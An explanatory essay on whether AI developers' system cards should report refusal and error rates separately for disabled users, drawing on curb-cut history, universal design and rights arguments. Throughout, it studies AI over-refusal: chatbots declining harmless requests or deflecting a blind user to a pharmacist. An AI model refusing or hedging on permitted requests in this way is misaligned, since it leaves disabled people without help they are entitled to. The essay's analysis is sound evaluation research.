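# Should AI safety evaluations report refusal and error rates for disabled users?

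## What safety reports count and how an average can hide a group

Disaggregated evaluation means calculating and reporting a system's test results separately for different groups of people, with or without an overall figure. Medical researchers do this when they report a drug's side effects for women and for men. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rarely do it for disability. They seldom record whether a user is disabled, and their safety documents usually give one refusal or error rate for all users. Whether they should report separate rates for disabled users depends partly on whether the rates differ and whether anyone can measure the difference, and partly on the reasons for reporting them, which vary considerably among supporters.

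Most of the published numbers come from system cards, the documents developers publish with their models to report safety tests and results. Outsiders have begun to study these cards. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from an AI safety center at a Norwegian research institute, compares one card from Anthropic, which makes Claude, with four of its earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The center wanted to judge how transparent and checkable the reporting is, and it did not test the models themselves.

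### Refusals and errors

A refusal occurs when a model declines a request. Many refusals are correct. For example, Anthropic wants Claude to decline when someone asks how to hide that they are starving themselves, but to answer a question about recovery from an eating disorder. Declining the question about recovery would be an over-refusal. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that a model declines. Developers publish it beside a measure of how the model handles harmful requests, because a model could avoid over-refusing by answering every request, or avoid helping anyone do harm by refusing every request.

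An error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong, and it is hard to interpret without knowing how errors are counted. Speech recognition is usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of wrongly inserted, deleted and substituted words divided by the number of words the person spoke. Suppose someone says "please call my sister and tell her I am late" and the system writes "please call my system and tell her I late". The system has substituted one of the ten words and dropped another, so the word error rate is 20%. Both mistakes count equally, although only writing "system" for "sister" ruins the command.

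Factual questions need a different measure, one that counts refusals separately from errors. On its Transparency Hub, a website that summarizes its system cards, Anthropic (2026) describes asking Claude Sonnet 5.5 questions on 41 subjects and marking each answer right, wrong or declined. Sonnet 5.5 got more questions right than its predecessor and also slightly more wrong, so it must have declined fewer. Because a model can make fewer errors by declining more questions, a report that gave disabled users' error rate without their refusal rate could mislead.

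### Disability and access

Disability scholars commonly contrast a medical model with a social one. In the medical model, disability is a condition of a person's body or mind, such as deafness or paralysis, which doctors diagnose and sometimes treat. In the social model, that condition is an impairment, and disability results when a person with an impairment encounters surroundings that other people built without considering it. For example, a staircase disables a wheelchair user, and a ramp removes that disability without changing the impairment. The 2006 United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities combines the two models by describing long-term impairments that can hinder people's participation when they encounter barriers.

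An evaluator who uses the medical model of disability will sort results by diagnosis, while one who uses the social model will look for the barrier and may find that it depends on the product. For example, a deaf person who reads and types English easily may have no trouble with a text chatbot but be unable to use a voice assistant.

Assistive technology is equipment, software or services that maintain or improve a person's capabilities. Examples include screen readers, which speak the text on a screen or send it to a braille display, and devices that speak aloud what their users select. Universal design means designing things so that as many people as possible can use them without special adaptation. Chatbots involve both, since a blind person may use a chatbot through a screen reader, and the chatbot's makers may not have labeled its buttons so that the screen reader can announce them.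 A refusal rate cannot capture this failure, because testers usually send their prompts straight to the model. The model can answer every prompt perfectly even if a screen reader user cannot operate the website it runs on.

### The Claude Fable 5.1 card

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is a detailed example of current practice. Both names refer to the same model, but Fable is for general use and Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted organizations. To measure over-refusal, Anthropic gave the model harmless prompts on sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages (Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian) and counted how many it declined to engage with.

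The refusal rate depends on how people reach the model. It was 0% on the API, which programmers use to connect their own software to Claude, and 0.34%, give or take 0.06 percentage points, on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer website. The difference comes from the system prompt, the instructions Anthropic places before each conversation on the website. But those instructions also raised the share of harmful prompts that the model handled harmlessly from 94.67% to 99.53%.

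Anthropic does break some of these results down, by subject:

| Harmless prompts about | Declined on the API | Declined on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 policy areas | 0% | 0.34% (± 0.06) |
| Child safety | 0% | 0.17% (± 0.17) |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0% | 0.45% (± 0.34) |
| Disordered eating | 0% | 0% |
| Elections (a separate set of 300) | 0% | 0% |

With margins this wide, the child safety and self-harm rates are hard to tell apart from the overall one. But breakdowns are more useful elsewhere in the card. On the API, Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to harmful prompts almost two percentage points less often than Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release. Because Anthropic had results by subject, it could trace most of that gap to questions about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give closely related practical details. In long conversations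 about suicide and self-harm, the model responded appropriately throughout in 60% of cases on the API and 94% on claude.ai, a difference that a single average would hide.

The card gives no breakdown by kind of user. Its safety section, which runs to about eighteen pages, mentions disability once, as one of the attributes in the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which Parrish and colleagues published in 2021. BBQ consists of short stories, each followed by a question. In the example that Anthropic prints, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old organize a book club, and the question is which of them was forgetful. In the ambiguous version, the story doesn't give enough information to tell, so the right answer is "unknown". In the other version, the story supplies the answer (the 22-year-old could not remember members' names), and the model should give it even though it runs against the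 stereotype. Testers record how often the model is right and whether its mistakes lean toward stereotypes (a positive bias score) or away from them (a negative one).

The model answered 100% of the ambiguous questions correctly, with a bias score of 0.03%, and 89.9% of the others, with a bias score of −0.91%. Each figure combines all the attributes tested, including age, race, gender, disability and socioeconomic status, and Anthropic gives no score for the disability questions alone. A combined bias score is even harder to interpret than a combined refusal rate, because positive and negative scores cancel. Suppose disability questions made up a tenth of the set and scored +9%, a clear lean toward stereotypes. If all the other questions scored about −2%, and the overall score were a simple weighted average, the total would still be −0.91%.

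A separate disability score on BBQ would be worth having, but it would not measure how often models refuse or fail disabled users. It would measure what a model assumes about disabled characters in BBQ's stories. A model could be free of stereotypes about blind people and still fail to read a photograph that a blind person took.

### Other recent cards

The same pattern appears in the other documents that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September and October 2026. Anthropic states in the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, that the model rarely over-refused harmless requests, but does not mention who might have made them. In its web summaries for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic splits some results by type of task, such as coding or operating a computer, and others by whether people use the API or claude.ai, but none by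 disability. Because a summary includes only selected results, a figure missing from one is weaker evidence than a figure missing from a full card.

OpenAI organizes its cards differently. The contents list of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated September 3, has headings for model safety, robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitorability. Model safety includes an entry for users under 18, and health includes one for mental health conversations with simulated users. No heading in those parts mentions bias or disability. The corresponding headings are much the same in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update dated October 7, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated October 26, which covers a model called GPT-6.1 Terra. Headings are weaker evidence than tables, since a disability result could appear under a heading about something else. They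 do show that OpenAI chose to organize one safety test around the user's age.

These documents come only from Anthropic and OpenAI and run to the end of October. They don't show what Google reports for its Gemini models. Anthropic announced its current Fable model on November 9 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. Either company could have changed its reporting practice with those releases.

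Refusal rates also don't show which model answered a question. Anthropic measured the 0.34% for Fable 5.1 without its products' additional safeguards. According to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, safeguards in the newer model flag many questions about biology and cybersecurity and pass them to less capable Claude models. Someone with a rare genetic disease who asks about an experimental gene therapy might therefore get an answer from an older model. That person would not be refused, but would get a different service from someone who asked about tax law. If disabled people ask such questions more often than others do, a count of refusals alone would not show this difference in service.

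### What 0.34% is compatible with

How much could one overall rate conceal? A little algebra gives the answer. Let *w* be the share of test prompts that belong to some group, *g* the rate at which the model refuses that group's prompts, and *r* the rate at which it refuses everybody else's. The overall rate *R* is the weighted average:

*R* = *w* × *g* + (1 − *w*) × *r*

Rearranged to give the group's rate, this becomes:

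*g* = (*R* − (1 − *w*) × *r*) / *w*

If *R* is 0.34%, as on claude.ai, and the model refuses 0.2% of harmless requests from everyone else, a group that supplies 1% of the prompts must have a refusal rate of 14.2%. Everyone else contributes 0.99 × 0.2, or 0.198 percentage points, to the average, so the group must account for the remaining 0.142 points with 1% of the prompts. The model would refuse about one in seven of the group's harmless requests, 71 times the rate for others. If the group supplied 5% of the prompts, its refusal rate would be 3%.

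| Group's share of prompts | Group's rate if others' rate is 0.2% | Highest possible rate (others' rate is 0%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.2% | 34% |
| 5% | 3% | 6.8% |
| 10% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 0.9% | 1.7% |

All of these figures are hypothetical. The card contains no evidence that Claude refuses disabled people 14.2% of the time, and an average of 0.34% is equally compatible with the model never refusing them. When a group is small, the average puts only a weak limit on that group's refusal rate. A group that supplied 0.34% of the prompts could, in principle, be refused every time.

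The margin of error that Anthropic reports measures uncertainty about the average, not the spread among groups, so it can't show whether one group's rate is much higher. A small uncertainty about the average can also mean a large one for a small group. If the true overall rate is between 0.28% and 0.40%, and the rate outside the group with 1% of the prompts stays at 0.2%, then that group's rate is between 8.2% and 20.2%.

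An average can also hide a rise in one group's refusal rate over time. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the over-refusal rate on claude.ai fell from 0.59% to 0.34%. Suppose the group that sends 1% of the prompts had a refusal rate of 5% under the older model and 14.2% under the newer one. The published averages would be the same if everyone else's rate fell from about 0.55% to 0.2%. A developer who tracked only the average would record an improvement and miss that the group's rate had nearly tripled.

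An average cannot hide a group when the overall refusal rate is exactly zero. Refusal rates cannot be negative, so they cannot cancel out as bias scores do, and the rate for every group in the test must also be zero. The 0% that Anthropic reports on the API comes close to this. The company gives other models' rates to two decimal places, with one as low as 0.01%, so even if 0% is a rounded figure, the true rate is presumably below 0.005%. A group with 1% of the prompts could then have had a rate of at most 0.5%. This is reassuring about the prompts in the test set, but it does not show how the model responds to prompts that were left out, or whether the set resembles what disabled people ask.

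### Three ways to build a breakdown

In most safety tests, the prompts don't belong to real users, so no share of them belongs to disabled people, as the algebra assumes. For its long-conversation tests, Anthropic has policy experts describe an imaginary user's persona, aims and tactics, and another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then writes the user's side of the conversation. Anthropic modeled its election prompts on patterns in real usage, but they are still test items that no voter sent. Nobody can sort such prompts by disability afterward, the way a hospital might sort its records by age, so someone has to construct the breakdown.

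The overall refusal rate also depends on which prompts the test's creators choose to include. If a model refuses 14.2% of disability-related prompts and 0.2% of all others, its overall rate is 0.34% on a set of 5,000 prompts in which 50 are disability-related. If 500 of the 5,000 are disability-related, the same model's overall rate is 1.6%.

One way to construct a breakdown is to write prompts that mention a disability. The cleanest design uses pairs, such as "How should I train for my first 10-kilometer race?" and the same question with "I have epilepsy" in front. Only the mention differs, so any consistent difference in the answers is due to it. Anthropic already uses this design to test political even-handedness, with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same thing from opposite political sides, and a Claude model grades whether the two answers are comparable in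 depth and quality and whether either is a refusal. Adapting the method to disability takes care because equal treatment is not always the goal. A runner with epilepsy may need advice that other runners do not, and a grader would have to separate useful adjustments from needless caution. The method also covers only people who tell a chatbot about their disability, which many have no reason to do.

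Another way is to collect tasks that disabled people typically bring, whether or not the prompt mentions disability, such as reading the label on a medicine bottle, describing the people in a photograph, asking how to give a drug through a feeding tube, or drafting a request for changed working hours. This can show whether a developer's rules make it harder for some people to get help with ordinary needs. A rule against solving CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, applies to everyone, but sighted people seldom need the help. However, someone must decide which tasks are typical, and an outsider's guess may be a stereotype. The comparison with other tasks is also imprecise, since a high refusal rate on questions about feeding tubes could reflect the medical risk of the subject rather than who is asking.

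The remaining option is to use inputs that disabled people produced, such as recordings of speakers with cerebral palsy, photographs taken by blind people, or messages composed with a switch (a single button that selects letters as a highlight moves across them). These tests come nearest to real use and can expose failures that test writers would not have imagined. They are also the hardest to arrange, because the evaluator must find people, obtain their consent and gather enough material for a stable figure. The results are also harder to explain. If a system does badly on blind users' photographs, the cause could be poor framing, poor light, the kind of object or the wording of the accompanying question.

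Suppose a blind man wants to know how many painkillers he can safely take, and photographs the packet with his phone. A paired test would ask a model for the safe dose twice, once with "I am blind" in the prompt, to show whether the model becomes more guarded when told of his disability. A task-based test would supply a clear picture of a packet and ask for the dosage instructions, to show whether the model will read medicine labels at all. Neither would show whether the model can handle the photo he actually took, in which his thumb covers the number. A model could do well on both tests and then read him the wrong dose, or it could read his photo accurately but, once he mentioned that he was blind, tell him only to ask a pharmacist. If a developer published a "disability refusal rate" without saying which kind of test produced it, readers could not tell which of these problems the developer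 had looked for.

Constructions that use mentions or tasks mostly measure refusals, because they change how the model interprets the request. Those that use real inputs mostly measure errors, although an error can lead to a refusal if the system mishears a harmless question as a dangerous one.

### Four positions on reporting

People who accept all of this still disagree about what developers should publish. Supporters of the curb-cut argument, named after the sloped curbs that wheelchair users need and people with strollers also use, want results by disability because the resulting improvements tend to help everyone. Supporters of a rights argument say developers owe disabled people these results even if nobody else benefits. A third group would break results down by interaction mode, the way a person gives input to a system or receives its output. Reports would then have lines for categories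 such as atypical speech or switch input, but not for disability itself. Others oppose requiring a breakdown because the figures could be unreliable, intrusive to collect or misleading once published.

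## The curb-cut argument for reporting results by disability

Designers speak of a curb-cut effect when a feature made for disabled people also benefits others, such as travelers who wheel suitcases down sloped curbs. Supporters of the curb-cut argument expect a similar benefit from disaggregated evaluation, in which developers look at disabled users' results separately. They think this would help developers find faults that other users have been putting up with.

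### How Berkeley got its curb cuts

Curb cuts existed before the disability rights movement made them famous. In the 1940s, a retired veteran in Kalamazoo, Michigan, grew tired of watching disabled veterans struggle with the city's high curbs and persuaded officials to cut ramps at four downtown corners, according to *Curb Cuts*, an episode of the design podcast 99% Invisible. The historian Bess Williamson suggests in her blog post *The People's Sidewalks* (2012) that Champaign, Illinois, was probably the first generally accessible city. She believes that Berkeley, California, which came later, was the first to plan a continuous route for wheelchairs.

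In the 1960s a group of disabled students at the University of California, Berkeley, lived in the campus hospital, the only university building that could accommodate wheelchair users. One of them was Ed Roberts, whom polio had paralyzed below the neck. Motorized wheelchairs let the students go out without an attendant, but only as far as the next curb. *Designing Berkeley's Wheelchair Route, 1970-1974* (Williamson, 2012) recounts how the city renovated the Telegraph Avenue shopping district after the 1969 riots over the university's plans for a plot of land known as People's Park. Following a new building code, the city put wide, flat ramps at the corners. Roberts's biographer, Scot Danforth, gives the activists more of the credit. In *Ed Roberts, Curb Cuts and the Origins of the Disability Movement* (Streetsblog USA, 2026), he describes them taking their own designs to the city council.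 On September 28, 1971, the council voted unanimously for immediate curb cuts at 15 named corners.

Eric Dibner, who worked as an attendant for disabled students in the 1970s, told 99% Invisible that the story of students breaking up curbs at night is "a little bit exaggerated". By his account, they mixed a bag or two of concrete and made ramps at a few corners. *The Activist Who Helped Bring Curb Cuts to America's Streets* (Crane, 2026) still opens with students slipping out at night with sledgehammers and chisels. At a 1980 protest in Denver, demonstrators in wheelchairs did strike curbs with sledgehammers for the photographers.

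In another popular version, which leaves out the activists, considerate designers help wheelchair users and then discover that everyone benefits. Aimi Hamraie's *Building Access* (2017), a history of accessible design, describes disabled activists who taught themselves to design and made their own ramps and curb cuts from whatever materials they had. In *Crip Technoscience Manifesto*, Hamraie and Fritsch (2019) see these ramps as a form of protest too, because they made it obvious that the street was inaccessible.

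Blind pedestrians relied on a sharp curb to find where the sidewalk ended, but the official ramps on Telegraph Avenue sloped gently into the road. The ramps also pointed diagonally into the intersection, which put wheelchair users in the path of turning cars. For the next round of building, disabled residents mapped more than 100 sites and proposed a steeper cut away from the main crossing, which was harder for wheelchair users to climb but suited a wider range of pedestrians. A single approval rating from "disabled pedestrians" for Berkeley's first curb cuts would have combined wheelchair users, who were pleased to have them, with blind people, for whom they made the street harder to use.

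### Universal design and its seven principles

Ron Mace, an architect and wheelchair user, coined the term "universal design" in a 1985 magazine article. He wanted architects to make every building accessible from the start, so that disabled people would not have to ask for alterations later. In 1997 Mace and nine colleagues published seven principles of universal design, which NC State University's *Center for Universal Design* reproduces with detailed guidelines.

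| Principle | What the designer should do |
|---|---|
| Equitable use | Make the design useful and marketable to people with diverse abilities |
| Flexibility in use | Allow for different preferences and abilities, for instance by offering a choice of methods |
| Simple and intuitive use | Make it easy to understand, whatever the user's experience, language skills or concentration |
| Perceptible information | Get necessary information across in any conditions and to people with any sensory abilities |
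| Tolerance for error | Limit the hazards and the harm that follow from accidental actions |
| Low physical effort | Make it comfortable to use without tiring |
| Size and space for approach and use | Leave room to reach and operate it, whatever the user's size, posture or mobility |

Equitable use is the principle most relevant to refusals. Its guidelines call for the same means of use for everyone, "identical whenever possible; equivalent when not", and for equal access to privacy, security and safety. Suppose a chatbot refuses to read medicine labels in photographs but answers typed questions about the same medicines. The rule is the same for everyone, but a sighted person can read the label and type the name, while a blind person may have no other way to learn what is in the bottle. To apply the guidelines, an evaluator would have to check whether both people can get the information.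 The guidelines also apply to safeguards. If a chatbot displayed a crisis line's number as a picture with no text description, its blind users would get less protection than its sighted ones.

Mace and the others wrote the principle of tolerance for error with users' mistakes in mind, such as pressing the wrong button. Designers should provide warnings and fail-safe features, and discourage people from acting without thinking when a task needs vigilance. The same precautions apply to mistakes made by AI systems. A voice assistant that mishears "call my sister" can ask for confirmation before it dials. This would prevent a wrong call but wouldn't change the word error rate, which counts misheard words whether or not they have consequences. A developer following this principle would also count the errors that users had no chance to catch.

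The principles never mention disabled people. Hamraie traces how, after the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, builders' magazines and textbooks began to present universal design as simply good design for everyone, with little connection to disability. Hamraie asks who counts as "everyone" and how designers know. A developer could answer the second question by testing the product with different groups and comparing the results.

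Universal design also includes the claim about shared benefits. Hamraie (2013) calls it "added value" in *What Can Universal Design Know?* and treats it as one of the movement's three basic tenets, along with accessibility for the widest possible range of people and accessibility built in from the start. The claim is older than Mace's term. After the Second World War, campaigners for what they called barrier-free design told architects that access for disabled people would benefit everyone.

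### Blackwell and Treviranus

Angela Glover Blackwell gave the argument its best-known form in *The Curb Cut Effect*, published in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2017. She disputes the suspicion that helping one group must hurt another. The essay is mainly about racial and economic inequality in the United States, and Blackwell uses the curb cut as a model for policy in general. She argues that when a country directs support to the people who most need it, "everyone wins", and that problems a society ignores among its most vulnerable people eventually weaken the whole economy.

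Blackwell supports this with cases beyond disability. Laws to protect small children in cars led to seat belt laws that have also saved adults. Flight attendants fought to end smoking on planes, which started a wider campaign that ended smoking in most public places. After New York added protected bike lanes, cyclists' risk of serious injury fell by 75% between 2000 and 2013, and pedestrians became 40% less likely to be injured. Blackwell chose these cases because they turned out well, so they show that benefits can spread but not how often they do.

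The bike lane figures also report cyclists and pedestrians separately. A total for all injuries could not have shown that both groups gained. Blackwell's account of the GI Bill, which paid for veterans' education after the Second World War, shows how a total can mislead. Nearly eight million veterans went to college under the law, but local governments decided how to distribute the money, and Black veterans received far less of it. Testing for a curb-cut effect therefore requires separate results for the group a change was meant to help and for everyone else.

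Jutta Treviranus, who teaches inclusive design at OCAD University in Toronto, is more concerned with what designers can learn from people whom products usually fail. In *How building with people who face barriers benefits everyone, especially during crises* (2026), Treviranus credits these people's needs with prompting the typewriter, email, captions and voice recognition. Businesses tend to concentrate on the 80% of customers who are easiest to serve, but Treviranus argues that the other 20% are "the first to know the signals of emerging risks". For example, the founders of Treviranus's graduate program designed it with students who had jobs, caring duties or disabilities, and let them attend in person, online or in their own time. When the pandemic closed campuses ten years later, the program needed no adjustment. This account comes from a teacher at the same university, but it describes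 a plausible mechanism, in which a barrier that few people had faced suddenly affected everyone.

Treviranus applies the same reasoning to statistics. In *The Importance of Peripheral Vision*, Treviranus argues that people plan around the biggest number or the average and so overlook those at the margins. In an interview for The Developer's *Design by AI*, Treviranus said that AI makes things better for people who are already doing fairly well and worse for anyone far from the average. The 2026 article goes further, claiming that statistical conclusions are wrong or inaccurate for such people. That is too strong, since many findings about average users also hold for unusual ones, though the average alone does not show which.

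Afsaneh Rigot, who studies how technology harms persecuted groups, makes a similar argument about human rights in the Belfer Center's *Don't Call Us Edge Cases*. Rigot wants companies to start designing from the cases they usually set aside as extreme.

Treviranus argues that inclusive design means designing with disabled people, and that designing for them is paternalistic. This matters for a breakdown by disability because a developer could write the test and decide what counts as a failure without involving disabled people. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) similarly argues that public participation in AI typically begins too late, after someone else has defined the problem and the criteria for success. Those criteria can change the result. When a model tells the blind man with the painkillers to ask a pharmacist, a developer might record a safe answer, while he would record a refusal.

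### The argument, premise by premise

None of these writers sets out a formal case for publishing AI results by disability. Put together from their claims, it would run as follows:

1. Disabled users meet some of a system's faults earlier, more often or in a worse form than other users do.
2. The same faults also affect other users, but less visibly.
3. Separate figures for disabled users reveal faults that an overall figure hides.
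4. Developers who see those figures fix the faults.
5. The fixes help everyone.
6. Therefore, developers should report separate figures for disabled users.

Imagine a voice assistant that treats one second of silence as the end of a request. It often interrupts people who stammer, and occasionally interrupts anyone who stops to think. Suppose people who stammer make 1% of all requests and the assistant cuts off 30% of theirs, against 2% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 2.28%, which a developer might well accept. The 30% would be harder to ignore. If engineers then made the assistant wait for two seconds, and the rates fell to 5% and 0.5%, the results for 100,000 requests would look like this:

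| Requests cut off | People who stammer (1,000 requests) | Everyone else (99,000 requests) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-second wait | 300 | 1,980 | 2,280 |
| Two-second wait | 50 | 495 | 545 |

People who stammer gain far more per person, but 1,485 of the 1,735 interruptions avoided, or 86%, would have happened to people who don't stammer. This is an example of the curb-cut effect. A fault that is rare among most users can still do most of its harm to them, because there are so many of them.

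The example depends on the premise that the same fault affects both groups. If the assistant had interrupted other people because of background noise, a longer wait would not have helped them, and the overall rate would have fallen only from 2.28% to 2.03%. Even when both groups share the fault, the longer wait adds a second to each of the 100,000 requests, or about 58 seconds for every interruption avoided. A person who never pauses gets a slower assistant with no benefit, so the fifth premise is false for that person, even though the change reduces the total number of errors. The engineers could avoid the problem by letting users set the wait themselves, which would follow Mace's principle of flexibility.

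The algebra in the previous section supports the third premise, at least for small groups. We need evidence about particular systems to know how often disabled users meet worse faults and how often fixes help other people. But even if every premise were true, the conclusion would not quite follow, because the premises don't show that measuring refusal and error rates for disabled users makes the product better, or that the rates should be published once they are collected.

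### From a better design to a number

The evidence for the curb-cut effect concerns things people use, such as ramps and bike lanes. A refusal rate helps nobody until someone acts on it, and it may not be enough to show what needs fixing. The Berkeley activists gave the city a map. If they had reported only that wheelchair users could not cross 90% of its intersections, the council would have known that it had a problem, but not where to build curb cuts. Similarly, a developer who learned that a model refused 14% of disabled users' requests would still have to find out which requests it refused and why.

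The best reply is that barriers tend to hide the people they exclude, and people rarely fix a problem they cannot see. Danforth recalls the old assumption that disabled people stayed home because they did not want to go out. He says some business owners still object to accessibility laws by claiming they have no disabled customers. Anyone who had counted wheelchairs crossing at a high curb would have found almost none and might have concluded that nobody needed a ramp. Product data can mislead in the same way. When a person gives up on a voice assistant after a week of interruptions, they send it no more requests, and the company's overall error rate falls. To learn about such users, the developer has to look for people who have trouble with the product, including some who no longer use it.

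Some historical evidence also suggests that measurement changes what people build. Hamraie (2022) explains in the MIT lecture *Critical Access Studies* that researchers at the University of Illinois measured disabled veterans and housewives after the Second World War. Their data shaped accessibility standards, laws and architects' handbooks, but also helped make the wheelchair user the standard image of a disabled person, at the expense of people with other disabilities. In a more recent example from Blackwell, the first plans for a light-rail line in Minneapolis and St. Paul overlooked neighborhoods where many people of color lived. Activists and officials got the rules changed, and planners now award points to transport projects that would improve racial equity.

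In each case someone tied the measurements to a decision. Architects had to meet a standard, and planners had to score a project before approving it. A figure in a system card would probably have little effect unless it were also tied to a decision. For example, a developer could promise not to release a speech system whose word error rate for any tested group was more than twice the overall rate. Without a commitment like this, the fourth premise holds only if the developer acts out of goodwill or under outside pressure.

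### From measuring to publishing

A developer could accept all of this and still keep the results private. Engineers can lengthen the assistant's wait without publishing the 30% figure, and users would benefit just as much if they never saw it. If the goal is better products, internal testing seems to be enough.

Advocates can answer with Blackwell's passing remark that an economist might call the curb-cut effect a "positive externality", meaning a benefit that goes to people other than those who pay for it. Economists generally expect companies to spend too little on such benefits, because they bear the whole cost and receive only part of the return. If one developer discovers why its system misunderstands people with cerebral palsy, rival developers and makers of speech devices could use the finding too, but only if they hear about it. As the benefits spread more widely, a single company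 has less reason to look for the fault, while the public has more reason to want the results. The curb-cut argument therefore supports publishing the results, provided that the figures come with enough detail for others to learn from them.

Publication also lets outsiders check whether anything has changed. Because the Berkeley council named 15 corners in its public minutes, anyone could go and see whether the city had cut the curbs there. If a developer announces that it has improved its product for disabled users but gives no earlier figure, outsiders cannot tell whether it has, or by how much. A regulator or an outside auditor could partly verify the developer's claims by inspecting confidential results, but that would not help a disabled person choose between two products.

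### A stronger and a weaker form

People who invoke curb cuts may be making either of two claims. The stronger one is that reporting is justified because other people gain from it, which is the natural reading of Blackwell's "everyone wins". This claim requires all five premises. It also requires that reporting lead to fixes that private testing would not have produced, and that the gains exceed the cost of collecting the data. Its practical appeal is that it gives a company with few disabled customers a reason to care. But if studies found that fixes for disabled users seldom helped others, this justification would disappear, however badly the system treated disabled people. Cathy Hannabach, who hosts a podcast for Ideas on Fire, objects to the implication that a feature only disabled people use would not be worth having.

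The weaker claim is that testing with disabled users is a good way to find faults early, which is closer to Treviranus's remark about signals of emerging risks. It requires that disabled users encounter the same faults as other users, and often enough to make testing easier. It does not require that everyone gain or that any particular fix succeed. In the voice assistant example, a tester who stammers would need nine requests to have a 95% chance of being cut off at least once, if each request carried the same independent risk. A tester with a 2% risk would need 149. A small company with only a few hours for testing would probably find the fault with the first tester and could easily miss it with the second.

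However, the curb-cut argument is mainly a reason to test products with disabled people before release, and developers can fix the faults they find without publishing a rate. The argument also does not apply to faults that only disabled users encounter. If a chatbot sends its answers to a braille display in the wrong order, the product may be useless to someone who reads by touch, but sighted users will never have that problem. Early warning for other users therefore gives the developer no reason to look for such a fault.

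## The rights argument: results are owed whether or not others benefit

Supporters of the rights argument treat the braille display that receives its answers in the wrong order as a central case. They hold that the person reading it has a right to the same service as a sighted customer, so the developer has a duty to find out whether they get it, even if no sighted customer would gain from the repair. Givens and Town (2022), who lead two American advocacy groups, the Center for Democracy and Technology and the American Association of People with Disabilities, make a similar argument in *In Our Tech Reckoning, People with Disabilities are Demanding a Reckoning*. They say companies have a legal and moral obligation to make products accessible and to audit them for unfair effects, and that bias audits should cover disability just as they cover gender and race.

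The comparison with gender and race supports reporting results for disabled users only where developers already report results by group. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gives no refusal rates for women or Black users either, so a developer could treat every group equally by reporting on none of them. A stronger argument has to start from the claim that disabled users are owed equal service, then show that providing it requires reporting their refusal and error rates.

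### Reid's case against relying on shared benefits

Reid (2024), in *The Curb-Cut Effect and the Perils of Accessibility without Disability*, warns lawmakers against justifying accessibility by what it does for other people. Reid, who writes about communications and disability law, accepts that other people do benefit. Optical character recognition, for example, began as a way to make printed books readable for blind people, and businesses later adopted it. But Reid objects to officials treating such benefits as a reason for accessibility. The US Department of Justice, for instance, counted the time that nondisabled people would save among the benefits of its rules on access to state and local government services.

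An argument based on benefits to other people no longer applies when they stop benefiting. Reid cites Derrick Bell, a legal scholar who argued that Black Americans made legal progress when their interests converged with those of white Americans. By the same logic, disabled people would get what they need only where their needs overlap with everyone else's.

A feature can work well enough for other people and still fail the disabled people who need it. A parent with a stroller needs a curb cut that is not too steep and has no large cracks. A wheelchair user also needs a level transition at the bottom, with no gap. Television captions spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s, but they often had mistakes, missing passages and long delays. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting, adopted quality standards for them only in 2014. If a newsreader speaks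 150 words a minute and 5% of the words in the captions are wrong, a half-hour program contains 225 mistakes. Someone glancing at a muted television in a bar might not care, but a deaf viewer relies on the captions to know what is being said.

Reid also draws on the design scholar Alex Haagaard, who finds that institutions are most willing to remove physical and sensory barriers, for instance with ramps and captions. They are less willing to provide plain-language versions, and least willing to let people take part at times that suit them. Reid points out that the measures that institutions prefer can be installed once for everybody. The others require an institution to deal with individual people's needs, and nondisabled people gain less from them.

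This process ends with accessibility as a by-product of some other goal. Before the COVID-19 pandemic, disabled Americans often asked to work from home, and courts and the federal employment commission routinely doubted that employers had to agree. Then offices closed, office staff worked from home, and commentators praised remote work for helping disabled people. When executives began calling staff back, those benefits dropped out of the discussion. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) highlights a newer case from Jonathan Zong and Frank Elavsky, who observe that web developers are adapting sites for AI systems to read, which happens to meet needs that disabled people have described for years with little response. If AI systems could read sites without the adaptations, developers would lose that reason to keep them.

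Reid concludes that policymakers should pursue accessibility "for the sake of the civil and human rights of disabled people". The chapter is about accessibility law and does not discuss refusal rates, but the argument applies to them too. A company that measures speech recognition errors to improve its product for everyone has no reason to continue once further work stops lowering the overall rate. By then it may have fixed the errors that disabled users share with others but not the errors that only disabled users encounter.

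The argument is weak on causation, because captions might have been just as bad, or might not have existed, if campaigners had never mentioned hearing viewers. Reid acknowledges the objection that this reasoning sacrifices good results for perfect ones, and credits the legal scholar Elizabeth Emens with showing that pointing out what others gain matters in principle and in practice. Reid replies that gains won this way can make later improvements harder to obtain if they benefit nobody else. The 2014 caption standards suggest that such improvements are possible, though deaf viewers waited more than a decade for them.

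### Lee's complaint about the anecdote

Crystal Lee came to disability and design partly through the curb-cut story but is now tired of hearing it. In a blog post, Lee objects to the popular version, which leaves out the activists. Lee's own version has activists using sledgehammers in the dark, an account that Eric Dibner called exaggerated.

Lee's more important objection is that designing for disabled people needs no further justification. Lee calls it "fine, if not desirable" to build something that only they will use. Lee also doubts that anyone can design for everybody, because needs conflict. If one person at a meeting has a severe allergy to animals and another has a service dog, no single room will suit both.

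Disabled users of AI products can also have conflicting needs. A person with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke, may want a chatbot to answer in short sentences, while a blind person may want it to describe a photograph at length. Changing the default length to suit one would hinder the other. If each has a right to a usable service, the developer can't offset one person's loss against the other's gain. It would have to offer a choice of lengths and check the results for both.

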